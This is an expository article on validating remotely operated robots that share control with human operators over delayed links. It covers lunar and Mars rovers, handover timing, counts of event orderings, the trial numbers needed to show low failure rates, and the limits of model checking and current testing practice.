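# Testing robots that share control with distant human operators

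## Remote robots, delay and divided control

A remotely operated robot works in one place while a person elsewhere directs some or all of what it does. Engineers use these robots on other planets, outside space stations, under the sea and on battlefields. Most carry software that can brake, avoid an obstacle or drive a short distance unaided, so the person, the software or both may control the robot's next movement. Showing that such a system is safe requires testing the robot, the software and the person together, over a link that delays every picture and command.

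A driver on Earth will share control of VIPER, a rover that NASA plans to send to the Moon's south pole to look for ice. *VERVE* (Wheeler, Allan and Gyorfi, 2025) describes how the driver will move it. The driver points the cameras and orders a pair of stereo pictures, which the rover takes and sends to Earth. Computers on the ground turn the pictures into a hazard map, which scores each 10-centimetre square of visible terrain by features such as slope and rock height. The driver then marks a waypoint up to eight metres ahead and sends the command, and the rover turns and drives there by itself. One such step takes about five minutes. The rover's top speed is 10 to 20 centimetres per second, and NASA's *VIPER Lunar Operations* puts the time between sending a command and seeing its result at 6 to 10 seconds.

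Suppose the rover is halfway to the waypoint when a new picture shows a rock beside a front wheel. The rock is not on the hazard map. The rover took the picture some seconds ago and has kept moving. The driver needs a moment to recognise the rock, and the order to stop takes more seconds to reach the Moon. By then the rover may have cleared the rock or hit it. If the rover has its own obstacle detection, the software may already have begun to steer around the rock, in which case the order arrives in the middle of a manoeuvre that the driver has not yet seen.

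The round-trip delay is the time the robot's picture takes to reach the operator plus the time a command takes to travel back. It excludes the operator's thinking time. *Human-Robot Interface for Teleoperated Robotized Planetary Sample Collection and Assembly* (2024) describes a link with the same delay *d* in each direction, where a command sent at time *t* reaches the robot at *t + d* and the operator feels its effect at about *t + 2d*. When the robot carries out a command, the picture the command was based on is as old as the round-trip delay plus the thinking time. With an eight-second round trip and two seconds of thought, that picture is ten seconds old.

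### From the joystick to full autonomy

People often use "teleoperation" for any control from a distance, but strictly it means continuous manual commands, as when a robot's wheels or joints follow the operator's joystick. *Space Telerobotics* (Fong, Zumbado and colleagues, 2013) places this at one end of a sliding scale and supervisory control at the other. In supervisory control, the operator sets goals or approves plans, watches, and steps in only when necessary. Ferrell and Sheridan introduced the idea in 1967, according to *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018). Its attraction was that the robot only had to reach the next intermediate goal instead of managing a whole mission alone. The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity worked this way, with controllers sending up sequences of commands each day and receiving recorded data in return. Full autonomy,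 in which no person directs the robot during its task, lies beyond this scale.

*Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ground robots in rough terrain, divides the scale more finely. In direct teleoperation, the robot executes every command, although the operator's display may highlight dangerous ground. In safeguarded teleoperation, the software checks each command and blocks unsafe ones, such as those that would cause a collision, but it never proposes a path. In shared-control teleoperation, the software also helps produce the motion. For example, the person gives a direction and the software works out how to follow it over the terrain. Under supervised autonomy, the software drives while the person sets policy and handles exceptions. Feng and colleagues treat these as points on a continuum and note that real systems often mix them.

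Even the modest safeguard complicates control over a slow link. An operator who pushes the stick and sees no movement cannot immediately tell whether the software blocked the command, the link lost it, or it is still on its way.

Shared control, in the broad sense, is any arrangement in which a person and the robot's own software both determine what the robot does, either at the same time or in turns. Sheridan and Verplank, working on undersea robots, called the first case *sharing* control and the second *trading* control. Abbink and colleagues exclude traded control from their definition of shared control, because a person who has handed over control is out of the loop until it comes back. The broad sense is more useful for testing, because the same robot may do both, and some of its worst faults may occur when it switches between them.

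When both are active at once, something has to combine their commands. The simplest rule is a weighted average,

*u = αh + (1 − α)r*,

where *h* is the human's command, *r* is the software's, *u* is what the robot executes, and *α* is a number between 0 and 1. At *α* = 1 the robot is under manual control, and at *α* = 0 it drives itself. Trading control is the special case in which *α* takes only those two values, and the design must then settle who may flip it and when. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, counted 32 papers that blended inputs and 12 that traded control among 195 published between 2020 and 2024.

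Blended control and traded control fail in different ways. Suppose a rover has a rock straight ahead, and the driver steers 20 degrees left to pass it while the software steers 20 degrees right. Either command would be safe alone, but with equal weights they average to zero, and the rover drives into the rock. Testers of blended control therefore have to examine pairs of commands. This accident cannot happen under traded control, where the danger is in the handover, because the person may take over a robot that is turning, braking or leaning on a slope.

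*Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) compared two ways of sharing control of a telepresence robot, a mobile machine through which a distant person can look around. In one condition, the robot drove itself until the operator pressed a button and took direct control. In the other, the operator used a joystick to modify the path while the software kept driving. The outcomes were similar in ordinary driving, but the rare failures could still be quite different, and those are what matter for safety.

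A handover of control is a transfer of authority over the robot between software and a person, or between two people. A takeover is a handover in which the person takes authority from the software. A handover changes the robot's mode, the setting that determines which commands it obeys and how it responds to them. The same push on a joystick may steer the robot in manual mode, adjust its path slightly in a blended mode and do nothing in an automatic mode. Over a delayed link, the robot can already be in a new mode while the operator's screen still shows the old one.

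### How long the delay is

For robots no farther away than the Moon, equipment usually adds more delay than distance does. A radio signal travels a kilometre and back in about seven millionths of a second, so nearly all the delay on a local link comes from cameras, video compression and computers. Force feedback, which lets the operator feel the resistance the robot meets, requires the shortest delay. Fong and colleagues write that manual control with force feedback and live high-resolution stereo video needs a delay of no more than 25 milliseconds.

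A signal takes only milliseconds to travel between the ground and a space station, but published delays range from 50 milliseconds to 10 seconds. Bualat, Carey and colleagues (2014), in *Preparing for Crew-Control of Surface Robots from Orbit*, expected a round trip of 50 to 100 milliseconds for an experiment with force feedback between the International Space Station and a robot on Earth. *On-Orbit Operations Simulator for Workload Measurement during Telerobotic Training* (2020) uses a delay of 0.3 to 0.5 seconds for ground controllers of the station's large arm, and doubles it to get a round trip of 0.6 to 1.0 seconds. Fong and colleagues give 3 to 10 seconds for the same arm, including the time to process commands and returning data. Much of this variation probably comes from differences in what each source counts, so it is worth checking what any quoted delay includes. Because of the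 delay, ground controllers moved the arm only through automatic sequences. They analysed the movements in simulators beforehand and worked only when they expected a reliable link.

A signal takes 2.56 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, according to *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026). In *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions*, Parisi, Panontin and colleagues expect an operational delay of 5 to 14 seconds on the coming lunar missions. They attribute the extra time to the Deep Space Network, NASA's system of large radio antennas.

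Delays of this order favour supervised autonomy over continuous joystick control, but joystick control is still possible. In NASA's *Lunar Terrain Vehicle (LTV) Remote Teleoperation Studies Under Four Lunar Communication Latencies*, operators drove a simulated rover at delays of 0, 4, 6 and 8 seconds and completed every planned route. With a delay, they drove more slowly, braked more often and reported a heavier workload. Delicate manual work tolerates much less delay. In the sample-assembly experiments of 2024, a one-second round trip did not reduce performance, but at two seconds the success rate of the assembly phase fell from 90% to 65%. The delay at which manual control stops working therefore depends on the task and on how much the operator can slow down.

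There is no such choice on Mars. Parisi and colleagues give a round-trip delay of up to 40 minutes. NASA's VIPER page gives 10 to 20 minutes, presumably because the distance between Earth and Mars varies widely. In practice, the gap between commands is even longer because controllers send a sequence only once per Martian day.

| Link | Signal travel time, both ways | Round-trip delay in operation | Control it allows | Sources |
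|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local radio | Microseconds | Depends on the equipment; 25 ms or less for force feedback | Manual, including by touch | Fong and colleagues |
| Space station and ground | Milliseconds | 0.05–0.1 s expected for a force-feedback test; 0.6–1.0 s or 3–10 s for the station's arm | Manual at the short end, automatic sequences at the long end | Bualat and colleagues; *On-Orbit Operations Simulator*; Fong and colleagues |
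| Earth and Moon | 2.56 s | 5–14 s expected; 6–10 s for VIPER | Short supervised steps, or slow manual driving | Parisi and colleagues; NASA |
| Earth and Mars | Up to about 40 min | Commands typically once per Martian day | Supervisory control by command sequence | Parisi and colleagues; Wheeler and colleagues |

These figures all apply only while the link is working. When astronauts on the station drove a rover in California in 2013, Bualat and colleagues recorded several losses of signal lasting between 1 and 20 minutes. During such a gap the robot has no operator, and when the link returns, the operator's picture may be up to 20 minutes out of date.

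### What "asynchronous" means

Human control is asynchronous when a command can arrive at any moment in the robot's activity, including moments that no test planner chose, and when it is based on an older state of the scene. Either condition can occur without the other. Someone standing beside a robot can hit the emergency stop at any moment, but acts on current information. When VIPER's driver chooses a waypoint while the rover is parked, the image is old, but little in the scene has changed since the camera took it. The hard case is when both conditions hold, as when the order to stop reaches a rover already steering around the rock.

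VIPER's routine mostly keeps the two conditions apart by having the rover stop and look before each drive. To save time, however, the driver points the camera and queues the next picture before the rover has arrived. The display marks whether the rover or its camera has moved since the latest picture, so the designers evidently expect pictures to become outdated.

Parisi and colleagues use "asynchronous" for exchanges between a crew and the ground under delay, which is close to the condition about old information. They draw on earlier trials with artificial delays, which taught that when a situation changes fast, the crew and mission control soon diverge in their actions and in their situation awareness (their grasp of what is happening and what will happen next). Some papers on remote touch instead use the word for pictures and force signals that reach the operator out of sync. This feedback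 problem can arise even when every command comes at a planned moment.

### The ladder of tests

Validation means showing that the whole system, including the people, safely does what it is needed for in real conditions. Verification is the narrower task of checking that the system meets its specification. Engineers can't begin testing in real lunar conditions, so they start with a simulation and replace its parts with real ones, step by step. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) sets out these steps for spacecraft.

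The first stage of testing uses only software, which makes thousands of runs practical. The simulation can be very detailed. Slides from NASA (2025) describe a VIPER simulator that models the low polar sunlight, camera noise and flare, and wheel slip in loose soil. In the next stage, the control software runs on the flight computer, which is still connected to a simulated vehicle. This reveals timing faults. At this stage, Hobbs and colleagues found that a neural network steering a small satellite issued commands too often for the satellite to settle between manoeuvres.

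A hardware-in-the-loop test connects further real components, such as sensors and motors, to a simulated vehicle or environment. *Digital and Robotic Twinning for Validation of Proximity Operations and Formation Flying* (2025) explains that this is done because digital models cannot fully capture the imperfections of flight hardware. Laboratory robots can physically reproduce the vehicle's motion in these tests. In a human-in-the-loop test, a real person controls or supervises the robot, which may itself be simulated or physical. Hobbs and colleagues use this step to evaluate the operator's workload and situation awareness, and the mechanisms that transfer authority between person and software. Trials in the field or in flight come last.

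Each test stage gives evidence only about the components that are real, not simulated, at that stage. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) applies this to a robot that has to grasp a satellite, where good agreement in ground tests of the approach cannot establish how the robot will perform at contact in space. The same reasoning applies to the operator, the part that test plans most easily leave out. The test sequence in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Space Robot Operations* (2026) runs from digital simulation to trials in orbit without a separate step for people. The drone sequence in *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (2025), which runs from simulation through hardware and indoor flights to the open field, also lacks one. Hobbs and colleagues include such a step in their framework but report no human test for their satellite,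 which is reasonable for a controller that points a satellite without planning from the ground. For a robot under shared control, the same omission would leave the operator's share of the control untested.

A test team can use a simulated operator, which is software that issues commands in place of a person. The software can send a command at ten thousand different moments, but it reproduces only the misreadings of an outdated picture that someone has programmed. Volunteers show real confusion and hesitation, but there are far fewer of them, and if the test lets them act only at set points, it can reveal their confusion only at those points.

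Tests that leave out the human operator, or let the operator act only at fixed points, leave some interactions untested. For example, if VIPER's driver sends commands only while the rover is parked, even a thousand successful tests would not show how the rover responds to a stop command that arrives when it is halfway around a rock.

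## Why the moment of a human command matters

Because a command rests on an old picture, a moving robot has covered some ground by the time it obeys. At a steady speed *v*, the distance is

*v*(*D + H + U*),

where *D* is the downlink delay, *H* the operator's thinking time and *U* the uplink delay. For a rover driving at 0.2 metres per second, with 3 seconds of delay each way and 1 second to decide, that is 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 metres. If the picture shows a rock one metre ahead, a stop command comes too late, even if the rover can brake instantly.

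A driver who knows the speed and the delay can allow for those 1.4 metres, but a change in what the robot is doing is harder to allow for. Suppose a rover turns, drives and brakes in stages of 20 seconds each, and the camera takes its picture at a random moment. In 7 cases out of 20, the rover will have begun another stage by the time the command arrives. If the stages last seven seconds or less, it always will have. A correction meant for a straight drive can then reach the rover in the middle of a turn.

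Thinking time alone can cause the same problem, even without a radio link. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) analyses a case from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulated missions. A captain was climbing to 5,000 feet with the autopilot's altitude capture armed, which would end the climb at that height. Near 5,000 feet, the autopilot switched by itself to a levelling-off mode and disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate. This cancelled the levelling-off mode, and with the capture disarmed, nothing remained to end the climb. The aircraft climbed past 5,000 feet and levelled off at about 5,500, after the captain noticed and stepped in. A tenth of a second is too short for anyone to see a mode change and respond to it, so the captain had almost certainly chosen the adjustment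 with the old mode in mind.

### Counting the possible orders

The captain's case involves two commands, arming the capture and changing the climb rate, and one automatic event, the approach to the chosen height. If the commands always come in that order, the automatic event can come before, between or after them. In Rushby's model of the autopilot, the aircraft climbs without a limit only when the event comes between the two commands.

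The number of orders grows quickly. Take a robot that goes through ten events in a fixed sequence while an operator sends three commands, also in a fixed sequence. Each way of interleaving them amounts to choosing which 3 of the 13 positions hold commands, so there are

C(13, 3) = (13 × 12 × 11) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 286

possible orders. A test that admits all three commands at one fixed point, such as before the rover sets off, examines one of them. With 20 events and five commands there are 53,130.

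These counts do not show that anything is dangerous. Many orders of events lead to the same result. A rover that receives a command to switch on its lamp just before a turn ends up in the same state as one that receives it just after. Automated checkers use this fact in partial-order reduction, which *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2013) describes as one of several techniques for searching only part of the possibilities without losing accuracy. Other orders are physically impossible, or too improbable to matter much. But 286 understates the variety in one respect, because it treats every arrival between two events as the same. A stop command that arrives a metre before the rock and one that arrives ten centimetres before it count as the same order, though only the earlier one may save the rover.

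### The cost of waiting for a rare failure

An obvious way to test whether a command's timing causes failures is to send commands at random moments. If each trial has a probability *p* of failure, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so after *n* trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

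The same arithmetic applies to the 286 orders. If exactly one of them is harmful and each trial picks an order at random with equal chances, a tester needs about 860 trials for a 95% chance of trying it. Software can easily run that many. With people, 3,000 trials at five minutes each, roughly the time of one VIPER driving step, would take 250 hours. The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use, so 3,000 drives by one expert would mostly provide evidence about that expert.

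Experiments with people are usually much smaller. Marcano, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of critical maneuvers based on shared control*, tested shared steering with eight drivers in a moving simulator. The car could resist an unsafe attempt to overtake, or steer away from a motorcycle that had entered its lane, and they reported better safety than without the assistance. But if each driver counts as one trial, even eight perfect results would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 31%, using the exact formula because the 3/*n* rule is too rough for so few trials. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025), one experienced operator made 20 manual recoveries by remote control, and the robot collided with itself once. One failure in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 22% for this operator alone. Samples this small are fine for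 developing a controller, but they can't establish that failures are rare.

### A person as a set of possible actions

Formal verification proves that a system meets its requirements instead of testing a sample of its behavior. In its most automated form, model checking, engineers describe the robot as a finite set of states with rules for moving between them. They describe the person in the same way, but many of the person's actions have no fixed time, so whenever one is possible, the model allows it to happen or not to happen. The checker follows every branch until it has visited every reachable state. Engineers usually write the requirements in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "this never happens" or "this eventually happens". If a path breaks a requirement, the checker prints the steps that lead to the violation.

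Rushby applied this to the autopilot. In the model, the pilot could act at any moment. A second small model represented what a pilot might reasonably believe, which is that once armed, the capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches its height or the pilot disarms it. The program searched for any state in which this belief did not match the state of the autopilot, and found the sequence from the simulator in 0.24 seconds. Rushby then tried a repair that two other researchers had proposed after studying the design by hand. The search found a new mismatch, and another after that one was fixed. It found none in the next version. Rushby did not know whether the model matched the real autopilot, so the result is evidence that the method works, not evidence about the aircraft.

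One of Rushby's variations is directly relevant to remote control. In it, the modelled pilot could forget at any moment whether the capture was armed, but before each action read a light that showed its true state. The search found no errors. The same light would not prevent errors if its signal came over a delayed link. The aircraft could reach its height while the signal was on its way, and the pilot, still seeing the capture as armed, would order a new climb that nothing would stop.

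The same weakness affects a requirement in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) that a robot notify its operator of mode changes in safety-critical operations. Over a slow link, the operator can send a command before the notice arrives, so the design also needs a rule for such commands. For example, each command could include the mode the operator saw, and the robot could refuse the command if that mode had ended. Stop commands would have to be exempt.

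### Astronauts and rovers

*Formal Verification of Astronaut-Rover Teams for Planetary Surface Operations* (Webster, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) is the closest formal work to the subject. It models an astronaut and a rover at a planetary outpost. The astronaut can take up construction, a geological survey, filming and other activities, and can change plans while the rover is busy. The rover must then abandon its current task and respond. Each time the astronaut considers an activity, the model gives a 25% chance of starting it. The exact figure doesn't affect the proof, because for any value other than 0% or 100% the checker follows both possibilities, that the astronaut starts the activity and that they don't.

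All four requirements for the rover held on every path. One was that the rover always films the exit after the astronaut decides to leave the habitat. The largest search covered about 1.5 million states in 70 seconds. To make the search feasible, Webster and colleagues had to cut the modelled working day from 12 hours to 5, reasoning that the remaining hours only repeated the same choices. That is plausible for this model, but the cut would be risky for a robot whose battery or memory fills or empties over a day.

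The proof covers less than a remote operator would need. The filming requirement has no deadline, so a rover that switched on its camera after the astronaut had left the airlock would still satisfy it. In the model, the rover also detects every change of plan with certainty. A model of a distant operator would have to include the delay in sending pictures and commands, and each message in transit multiplies the number of states.

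This growth, known as state explosion, is the main practical limit of model checking. Bolton and colleagues wrote in 2013 that techniques for combining discrete steps with continuous motion could handle at most about six continuous quantities. A rover's position, heading and speed already use four. Engineers can instead divide the system and check its parts separately. *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues, 2020) applies a mixture of formal and other techniques to the separate software components of an autonomous version of the Mars rover. In shared control, however, a badly timed command may expose a fault only in how the components interact.

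Recent work has paid more attention to time in the requirements. *Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, November 2026) translated 146 requirements for a robot that helps people dress into a structured language that NASA developed. This produced 117 distinct requirements, 70.1% of which required something to happen immediately or before something else. The original wording was often too vague to check. "Timely", for instance, became five time steps in one requirement and 30 seconds in another, and settling such points took about ten hours of discussion with a specialist in the dressing task.

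A dressing robot touches the person it serves, so it is fairly clear when a command to stop "immediately" takes effect. For a remote rover, the requirement needs to specify whether stopping time is measured from when the driver presses the button or from when the command arrives. With an uplink delay of 3 seconds and a speed of 0.2 metres per second, the rover travels 60 centimetres between those two moments.

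### Checking the model against people

A proof about a model is only as reliable as the model, so it makes sense to test the same requirement in other ways. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) does this for a humanoid robot that hands an object to a person. The robot picks up the object, holds it out and waits. It should let go only if its sensors show that the person is looking at the object, touching it and pulling on it. The team estimated the success rate using a model checker that computes probabilities, a physics simulation, and trials in which ten volunteers made ten attempts each.

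| Method | First estimate of success | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Almost 100% | 88.0% |
| Simulation | 80% (100 runs) | 87.8% (500 runs) |
| Volunteers | 88% (100 attempts) | No change |

The simulated robot dropped the object in a fifth of its runs, while the real one dropped it in 3 of 100 separate trials. The formal model did not include drops. Putting the measured sensor errors into the formal model barely changed its estimate, because the modelled robot could read its sensors repeatedly until it got a good result, whereas the measured error rates were for whole attempts. When the team allowed only one reading per attempt, the estimate fell to 90.0%. Adding dropped objects and a rare software crash lowered it to 88.0%.

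The final agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Webster and colleagues adjusted both models to fit the 100 attempts by volunteers and did not then test the adjusted models against new attempts. The comparison usefully revealed errors in the models, but it did not show that they could predict a success rate in advance.

The gaps in the tests matter more for the timing of commands. The robot was required not to let go unless the person was ready. The simulation tested this requirement 53 times in 500 runs, but the volunteers never did, because they had practised, were trying to succeed and were always ready. The simulation never brought the robot within 10 centimetres of the person, so it could not test the close-range speed limit, which the volunteers' attempts tested 90 times. The control software also crashed once in the 500 simulated runs and never in the 100 human attempts.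 If the true crash rate is one in 500, 100 attempts have an 82% chance of missing the crash.

*Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots* (Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues, 2015) uses a similar simulation to study how to find such gaps automatically. Its method, coverage-driven verification, comes from computer chip design. A program generates tests, and during each run, monitors check every requirement. A record shows which situations have occurred, and engineers then aim new tests at those still missing.

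Tests with random human behaviour missed important cases. In 100 tests with random sequences of human actions, the robot never reached the point of letting go of the object, because the simulated person never completed the procedure correctly. Another 100 tests, which forced the person at least to start the robot, never reached that point either. Four tests derived from a model of the procedure reached it twice, and in one of the four the robot hit the person while moving faster than its safety limit of 250 millimetres per second. Another 100 random tests produced only seven of the 20 reachable combinations of human behaviour and robot outcome, and tests derived from the model covered the other 13.

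Timing alone could change the outcome. The robot ran out of time in only seven of 160 model-based runs. Araiza-Illan and colleagues then shortened the time limits and repeated nearly the same set of action sequences, and the robot ran out of time in 160 of 180 runs. Code coverage, a common measure of the share of program lines that a test executes, can easily miss this difference because a line counts as covered whether the person acted early or late.

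These experiments concern handing over an object, but handing over control is similar in some ways. In both cases, one side must establish that the other is ready, decide within a time limit, and let go neither too early nor too late. Just as the robot must not release an object before the person is ready, the software should not give up control until the operator has an up-to-date picture and a hand on the controls. The techniques for finding untested combinations also apply to handing over control.

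The numbers do not apply to a rover, and neither does the assumption that waiting is safe. The robot can keep holding a table leg while a person hesitates, but a rover on a slope may have no equally safe way to keep control while its driver hesitates, especially if the software is giving up control because it can't cope. The person receiving an object also sees and feels the robot directly, without delay, and the robot announces when it is ready. None of these tests let a real person intervene unannounced, based on an old picture.

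### Can a complete model replace people?

For some requirements, tests with real people are almost unnecessary if the model allows the person to do anything at any moment, because the search already includes whatever a volunteer might do. Suppose a checker shows that a stop command halts the rover from every state, whatever commands came before. If the model represents the rover correctly, that result holds however often people send each command.

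An operator who can send any command can order the rover over a cliff, so no design is safe unless the software can refuse commands. But if the software can refuse every command, the operator has no real control. Designers therefore have to restrict what the operator does in their model. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes several ways to model the operator, including as a source of uncertainty, an adversary or a collaborator. A design that withstands an adversary is very safe, but requiring this can rule out a useful robot because of mistakes that nobody would make. Assuming a cooperative operator avoids this problem, but that assumption needs evidence from real people.

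A model that is too loose also produces false alarms. Rushby's autopilot model allowed the aircraft to reach its target height before approaching it, which is impossible. This does no harm when the search finds nothing, because the real system can do less than the model. When the search finds something, someone has to work out whether it could really happen. Even a real flaw may not matter in practice. Bolton and colleagues describe a check of a medical infusion pump, which found that a key press could hide the message that the pump was delivering medicine. They point out that such a finding does not establish that a user would become confused.

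A model can also include an action and still get it wrong. When the object-handing robot failed to register that a volunteer was pulling, the recordings showed that the volunteer had pulled more gently than usual. The simulated person had always pulled with at least 5 newtons, because nobody had thought of gentler pulling until the volunteers did it. The team had to lower this minimum to 1 newton to reproduce the failures.

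The biggest gap is that a checker can show that a harmful order of events exists, but not how often it will occur. Adding probabilities to the model only helps if someone has measured them, and they are unlikely to be constant. Feng and colleagues note that when operators intervene depends on their workload, their situation awareness and how difficult the task seems. Operators also tend to step in when something looks wrong, which is often when the robot is turning, braking or has poor grip. Tests that send commands at uniformly random moments could therefore underestimate the danger, and measuring the failure rate at different moments requires separate tests. Operators also change how they drive once they know about the delay.

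Formal models are still useful for deciding which human tests to run. Rushby presents model checking as an addition to experiments with operators. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines it with simulated agents to look for cases in which automation surprises pilots. Testers could also combine it with volunteer trials. If a checker finds one harmful order among the 286, testers can stage that order in every trial. Sixty trials without a failure would then put the failure rate in that situation below about 5%. If commands came at random moments, the same 60 trials would have an 81% chance of never producing the situation.

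## What present testing practice covers

Developers need no special equipment to stage a badly timed command and repeat it with volunteers, so if they saw the need for such tests, published examples should exist. For *Before Autonomy Takes Control*, Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues (2026) searched broadly for literature on testing robot software. Their search of the Scopus database for papers that mentioned both robots and tests returned 21,068 results. After filtering these by title and abstract and adding others by hand, they had 247. The filtering took considerable judgement. When two reviewers independently judged the same 60 titles, they agreed on only half of them, and the team then used titles to exclude only the obvious cases.

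Chur and colleagues sorted the papers using the categories of international software-testing standards. These include no category for human-robot interaction or handover of control, so the review gives no count of papers on either. It cites two papers on testing the safety of human-robot interaction in simulation and two on testing it with real robots. It also describes a method for finding unexpected human actions that would make a robot dangerous, and a usability study of an interface for taking remote control of a service robot in exceptional situations. The lack of a handover category is only weak evidence that handover is neglected, because a paper on it could be classed under usability or safety. The search also covered only computer science and engineering, and much research on operators appears in psychology journals.

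Among the papers on test environments, 43 cover simulation and 13 cover real-world testing. Chur and colleagues warn that simulating moving things, especially humans, is often infeasible, and give pedestrians as their example. A remote operator is easier to simulate in one respect, because the robot's software receives only messages from the operator. HAROS, a tool they describe, already varies the timing, order and content of messages to find sequences that break a rule.

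A test can include a human command without covering commands that arrive late. In one worked example, a restaurant robot standing in the kitchen receives an order to go to Table 3. It must avoid obstacles, stay below 0.8 metres per second and stop within 0.3 metres of the table. The order always arrives while the robot is standing still, and what the sender could see makes no difference. To test a late command, the tester would have to specify both the robot's state when the order arrives and the older state that the sender saw.

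The tester would also have to decide what counts as a correct response, a difficulty software testers call the oracle problem. If the order to go to Table 3 arrives while a customer at Table 5 is lifting a bowl off the robot's tray, the robot could leave, wait or ask for confirmation. Chur and colleagues consider the oracle problem particularly hard in robotics because several responses may be acceptable.

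### Why automation removes the operator

An older survey helps explain why tests leave people out. *Simulation for Robotics Test Automation*, by Afzal, Katz and colleagues, reports a November 2019 survey of robot developers recruited through forums, mailing lists and social media. Of the 151 developers who started it, 82 finished, and 69 of those (84%) had used simulation for testing. Forty-two of the 69 had tried to automate those tests, and 33 of those 42 reported difficulties.

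Afzal and colleagues grouped the complaints into ten obstacles. Lack of realism, complexity and missing features affected any use of simulation. When testing, developers also struggled with runs they could not repeat exactly, the labour of building scenarios and the cost of computing. Those who tried to automate found that simulators often needed a screen or a person clicking buttons, and were hard to connect to systems that automatically test each software change. They also complained about crashes, timing errors and unstable programming interfaces.

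The lack of a human operator is not among the ten. If anything, the developers wanted less human involvement. One of them had to use a program that simulated mouse clicks because the simulator could not run unattended. Their preference is sensible, since nobody can sit at a joystick every time a programmer changes a line of code. But it also means that a test suite can grow for years without any test that involves a person.

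Many of the developers also wanted simulations to run faster than real time, but a human operator cannot speed up to match. At ten times normal speed, 20 seconds pass in the simulation while an operator thinks for two seconds. Tests with people therefore have to run at normal speed.

Repeatability matters in tests of late commands. Suppose a stop command arrives a tenth of a second after a mode change and the simulated robot crashes. If the simulator delivers messages in a different order on the next run, the crash may not recur, so the developers cannot tell whether they have fixed the fault.

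The survey is seven years old, and its percentages describe 82 volunteers, not the whole profession. Some of the obstacles have probably shrunk since then. Chur and colleagues still list automation and reproducibility among the main challenges in 2026, but they partly cite this survey, so their list is not independent confirmation.

### Satellites: people in the plan, not in the results

The spacecraft framework by Hobbs and colleagues at the Aerospace Corporation includes human-in-the-loop tests, whose equipment could later be used to train operators. The framework divides autonomy into three parts: perception, reasoning and acting, and collaboration and interaction. However, the paper covers only the verification of reasoning and acting, and leaves collaboration and interaction to future work. Neither its flowchart from simulation to orbit nor the shorter test sequence it recommends for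 future missions has a step for people.

The case study is a CubeSat, a small satellite built from standard units. A neural network chose where to point the satellite to keep a sensor on its target and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. The team ran thousands of tests in a basic simulation, ten on the flight processor and eight with the attitude-control hardware connected, and then tested the network in orbit. The flight closely matched the ground tests. The largest differences occurred while the satellite was settling after big turns. The team made this comparison after the flight, starting each simulation from the satellite's actual initial state. The comparison therefore shows that the models were accurate, but it doesn't quite show that they could have forecast the flight.

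The software controlled only the satellite's attitude (the direction it faced), and the work was not about human takeover. A satellite turning on the spot is also much less likely to hit something than one changing its orbit.

Still, the flight illustrates why takeovers need their own tests. The team had developed a monitoring program that predicts whether the neural network will keep meeting its requirements. On the flight data, the predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, and at about 1,250 seconds the sensor strayed more than the permitted 30 degrees from its target. The satellite was right to turn away, because the Sun was getting too close. A 350-second warning would give an operator plenty of time to take over, even from as far away as the Moon, but an operator who responded by turning the sensor back would have pointed it towards the Sun. Hobbs and colleagues tested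 the monitor's prediction, but not how an operator would respond to it.

STARS, an earlier project at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, got as far as building the operator's controls. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) describes the project, in which neural networks steer satellites that inspect another spacecraft. A human supervisor can choose between trained networks and can rank, adjust or switch off the safety limits. If the result is still unacceptable, the supervisor can override the network with scripted commands.

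The STARS team connected this interface to a laboratory where drones fly in place of satellites, and the user's changes took effect in real time, which is evidence that the interface works as software. The reported tests did not examine whether operators understand the interface or trust the system to the right degree, which the team planned to study with experienced spacecraft operators. The tests also did not examine how a delayed link affects the supervisor.

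### The Moon and crewed missions

*A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* (2025), by engineers from MDA Space, NASA and other organisations, involves people much earlier. After ground testing, people on Earth first operate the robot while its software only advises. The software then takes over the same tasks, with people approving its plans and holding a remote stop button. In the last phase, the software works alone. The first operational phase takes place on the Moon, so the operators face a real delay of 2 to 3 seconds, according to the paper.

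The approach partly follows Orbital Express, a 2007 mission in which one satellite autonomously docked with another and serviced it. At first, the system stopped at "authority to proceed" points until ground controllers confirmed that it could continue. The team gradually removed these points, and the final scenario ran without any.

Approval points are easier to test because the robot has stopped and is waiting. But a person can press the remote stop at any time, so testing it properly would take many trials. The method bases the number of trials for each task on the risk that the people responsible will accept, with 99.7% success as an example. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 1,000 trials without a failure. The paper divides a robotic arm's work into five tasks: finding an object's handle, moving to it, gripping it, moving the object and letting go. Testing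 the stop command to the same standard during each task would take about 5,000 trials, or more than 17 days of continuous work at five minutes per trial.

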